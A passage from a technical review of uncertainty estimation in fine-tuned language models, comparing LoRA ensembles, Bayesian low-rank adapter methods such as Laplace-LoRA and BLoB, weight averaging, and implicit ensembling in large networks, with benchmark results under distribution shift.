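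### Low-rank adapters

Language models today are far larger than DistilBERT, and engineers often fine-tune only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. With $m=n=4096$ and a rank of $r=8$, the full matrix has 16.8 million entries and the adapter has only 65,536. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product $BA$ is therefore zero, so every member of a LoRA ensemble starts with exactly the pretrained model's predictions, whatever its random seed.

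Adapters also make Bayesian methods computationally practical, because the posterior only has to cover $A$ and $B$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that such methods should help in fine-tuning rather than in pretraining, because pretraining datasets are so large that they leave little uncertainty about the weights, and large pretrained models already seem reasonably well calibrated. The paper's method, Laplace-LoRA, fits a Gaussian around a trained adapter without changing the adapter.

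*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) instead learns the distribution during fine-tuning. The method, Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation, gives each entry of $A$ an independent Gaussian distribution and uses a point estimate for $B$. It minimises the usual variational objective over the adapter alone.

Making $B$ random as well would add large fluctuations early in training, when the model should still behave like the pretrained one. With only $A$ random, the distribution over the full weights still includes correlations that an ordinary mean-field Gaussian leaves out. Each weight is $W_{ij}=W_{0,ij}+\sum_k B_{ik}A_{kj}$, so two weights in the same column depend on the same random entries of $A$ and are generally correlated.

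*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of Gaussian on $A$ but starts from an already trained adapter. The method then searches for the largest amount of noise that keeps performance on familiar data within a set tolerance.

### Shifted question sets

Early results for LoRA ensembles were favourable. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) reports better accuracy and calibration than a single adapter on multiple-choice questions, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. It also reports better results than ensembles based on last-layer fine-tuning or dropout. In a test of sentiment classification without shift, *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) had better accuracy, log loss and Brier score than Laplace-LoRA, but Laplace-LoRA had a slightly lower calibration error. In most of the paper's experiments, a single network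 with an adapter was better calibrated than an ordinary 16-member ensemble. Some of the good calibration of LoRA ensembles may therefore come from restricting what fine-tuning can change.

To test several methods under shift, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on elementary science questions from OpenBookQA. They then tested it on other science questions from ARC, a mild shift, and on college chemistry and physics questions from MMLU, a larger one.

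| Method | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge calibration error | ARC-Challenge log loss | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry calibration error | Chemistry log loss | Physics log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 66.2% | 0.222 | 1.16 | 40.6% | 0.217 | 1.56 | 1.66 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69.0% | 0.195 | 1.08 | 42.7% | 0.179 | 1.59 | 1.67 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 67.3% | 0.076 | 0.86 | 43.8% | 0.120 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
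| Laplace-LoRA | 69.1% | 0.058 | 0.81 | 44.1% | 0.108 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| BLoB, mean weights only | 69.9% | 0.140 | 0.89 | 41.7% | 0.151 | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 67.7% | 0.096 | 0.83 | 44.8% | 0.098 | 1.38 | 1.46 |

All three main methods did much better than the single adapter. BLoB did best on the easier ARC questions, with a log loss of 0.60 against 0.69 for the ensemble and 0.70 for Laplace-LoRA. On the college questions, the ensemble and Laplace-LoRA had lower log loss than BLoB, even though the ensemble had only three members and BLoB drew ten samples.

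These adapters gained from ensembling although they shared a starting point, so the DistilBERT result doesn't apply to every language model. Most of the gain was in calibration, though, and the ensemble's accuracy was at most about three points above the single adapter's. The physics results are also a poor measure of knowledge of physics. No method got more than 33% right. Giving four possible answers equal probability would score 1.39, about the same as the best methods, so a method does well on such a test mainly by not being confident.

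More recent results are also mixed. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) trains a probabilistic adapter from start to finish on OpenBookQA and tests it on shifted questions. On computer science questions, its accuracy was 46.3%, against 42.0% for a single adapter and 41.1% for an ensemble of checkpoints from one training run. On engineering questions, its accuracy was 37.5%, against 41.2% for the single adapter and 44.4% for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling doesn't change a model's accuracy, so the 3.2-point gap between it and the single adapter must come from differences between training runs. Differences of that size on these small question sets are therefore weak evidence for any method.

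### A broader benchmark in 2026

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, doubt that the usual question sets can distinguish between the methods. They tested the newer Qwen3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters for text and 8 billion for text with images. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised one Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. When the adapter makes so little difference, modeling uncertainty about it can have little effect. On OpenBookQA, a single adapter with temperature scaling was about as well calibrated as BLoB and training-free Bayesianization at every model size.

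They therefore added tasks on which fine-tuning makes a large difference, such as evaluating logic circuits, where accuracy rose from 38.7% to 84.2%. Higher accuracy did not always come with better probabilities. On Winogrande, a test of common sense, fine-tuning on a small training set raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0% but also raised the log loss from 1.66 to 2.61. Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than a single adapter on small Winogrande training sets. With larger training sets, all the methods performed similarly, as one would expect if more data reduce uncertainty about the adapter.

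In a test under shift, an 8-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned to answer questions about radiology images and then tested on images with added noise. Every method lost accuracy as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, the single adapter was confident (low entropy) on the questions it got wrong, whereas BLoB, Laplace-LoRA, training-free Bayesianization and ScalaBL, a related variational method, were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive, unlike in the 2019 image benchmark, where it did poorly under strong corruption.

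Samplawski and colleagues found that BLoB, ScalaBL and training-free Bayesianization often did better than ten-member LoRA ensembles while needing less training. Laplace-LoRA was inconsistent and needed far more memory on large models. Some of the same researchers developed ScalaBL, so a comparison by others would be useful. The saving in computation is smaller than it was for full networks. A typical training run took 5 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so ten adapters need at most a few hours. All the sampling methods used ten forward passes per prediction, as the ensemble did.

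### Averaging the weights

Fine-tuned networks also permit a cheaper kind of averaging. Let $f(x,\theta)$ be a network's raw outputs and $\bar\theta$ the mean of $M$ sets of weights. Expanding each network's output around $\bar\theta$ gives

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}f(x,\theta_m)=f(x,\bar\theta)+\nabla_\theta f(x,\bar\theta)\cdot\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta_m-\bar\theta)+\dots$$

The first-order term is zero because the deviations from the mean cancel. If the networks are close together, a network with the averaged weights therefore gives almost the same outputs as the ensemble in one forward pass. The approximation fails for networks trained from different random starts because their hidden units may be in different orders.

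*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach of averaging the weights of networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint with different settings. The paper reports higher accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet, but not the better calibration that ensembles provide. DiWA (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) averages weights from independent fine-tuning runs to improve accuracy on new kinds of images. The success of both methods suggests that fine-tuned networks often stay in one region of low loss. This is consistent with the suspicion about DistilBERT, but the WILDS image results show that networks from a shared checkpoint can still differ enough for an ensemble to help.

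BLoB allows a similar comparison within one distribution over weights, because the distribution's mean is a single set of weights. On ARC-Challenge, the mean was more accurate than the average over ten samples (69.9% against 67.7%), but its calibration error was higher (0.140 against 0.096). Disagreement between samples lowers the confidence of their average, and a single set of weights lacks this effect. An engineer who needs only the most probable answer may therefore prefer to average weights, while one who needs reliable probabilities has a reason to run several forward passes or at least to recalibrate.

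### Large models as implicit ensembles

Larger pretrained models often have better uncertainty estimates without any averaging. *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extends pretrained transformers for images and text with BatchEnsemble and a modified last layer. Across 40 datasets, including shifted ones, reliability improved both with these extensions and with model size, up to about a billion parameters.

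Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a possible reason. His argument starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If individual networks' predictions vary with variance $\sigma^2$, the averages of $M$ networks vary with variance $\sigma^2/M$. Groups of ten networks therefore disagree with each other much less than single networks do, and in the limit they don't disagree at all. The mutual information among all the networks splits into two parts:

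$$\mathrm{MI}_{\mathrm{all}}=\mathrm{MI}_{\mathrm{between\ groups}}+\mathrm{MI}_{\mathrm{within\ groups}}$$

As the groups of networks grow, the disagreement between their averages goes to zero. Someone who sees only the averages would conclude that the models agree, although the individual networks may still disagree a great deal. Kirsch proposes that a wide network works like such a group. Its layers average over many units, so copies of the network make similar predictions even though their parts differ.

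The evidence for explicit groups is strong. When 24 CIFAR-10 networks were divided into groups of one to twelve, the mutual information between groups on pictures of house numbers shrank as the groups grew, and detection of those pictures slowly got worse. The evidence for single wide networks is more indirect. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on MNIST, widening the members reduced their disagreement while accuracy stayed about the same. Detection of clothing pictures improved slightly despite the lower disagreement.

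Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden ensemble members. He trained ten masks on one wide MNIST network, each of which kept a different part of the weights. The ten masked networks disagreed almost as much as a real ensemble of wide networks, but their combined entropy was worse than the original network's at detecting out-of-distribution images. In pretrained image classifiers, he removed the last averaging step so that each part of the image gave its own prediction. Disagreement among these predictions helped to identify errors in some networks, but most of the benefit disappeared after temperature scaling. None of the experiments used a language model, and Kirsch states that they are consistent with implicit ensembling but do not prove that it causes the loss of disagreement.

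If he is right, ensembling large models should help less even when each member is pretrained separately, whereas separate pretraining should restore the benefit if shared starting weights are the main problem. Ensembling Lafage and colleagues' separately pretrained transformers raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 1.5 points, which slightly favours the second explanation. But they did not compare this gain with the gain from ensembling transformers fine-tuned from one checkpoint, so both effects may be present.

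### What carries over from training from scratch

Deep ensembles keep their advantage on shifted images when the members are fine-tuned convolutional networks, and making the members Bayesian still adds little. The advantage doesn't carry over reliably to language models. Ensembles had no accuracy advantage on either DistilBERT task, and with LoRA adapters they mostly improved calibration, where variational methods often matched or beat them.

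The poor reputation of mean-field variational inference also does not carry over to pretrained models. It failed in large networks when it had to approximate the posterior over millions of randomly initialized weights, but with good pretrained weights it only has to do so for a last layer or a small adapter. Its log loss on the DistilBERT tasks shows that accuracy alone is not enough to judge it.

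Anyone fine-tuning a model can check whether an ensemble is worthwhile by training two members and measuring how often they disagree on data like that expected in deployment. If they rarely disagree, more members from the same checkpoint are unlikely to help, and temperature scaling is a first step that needs less compute.
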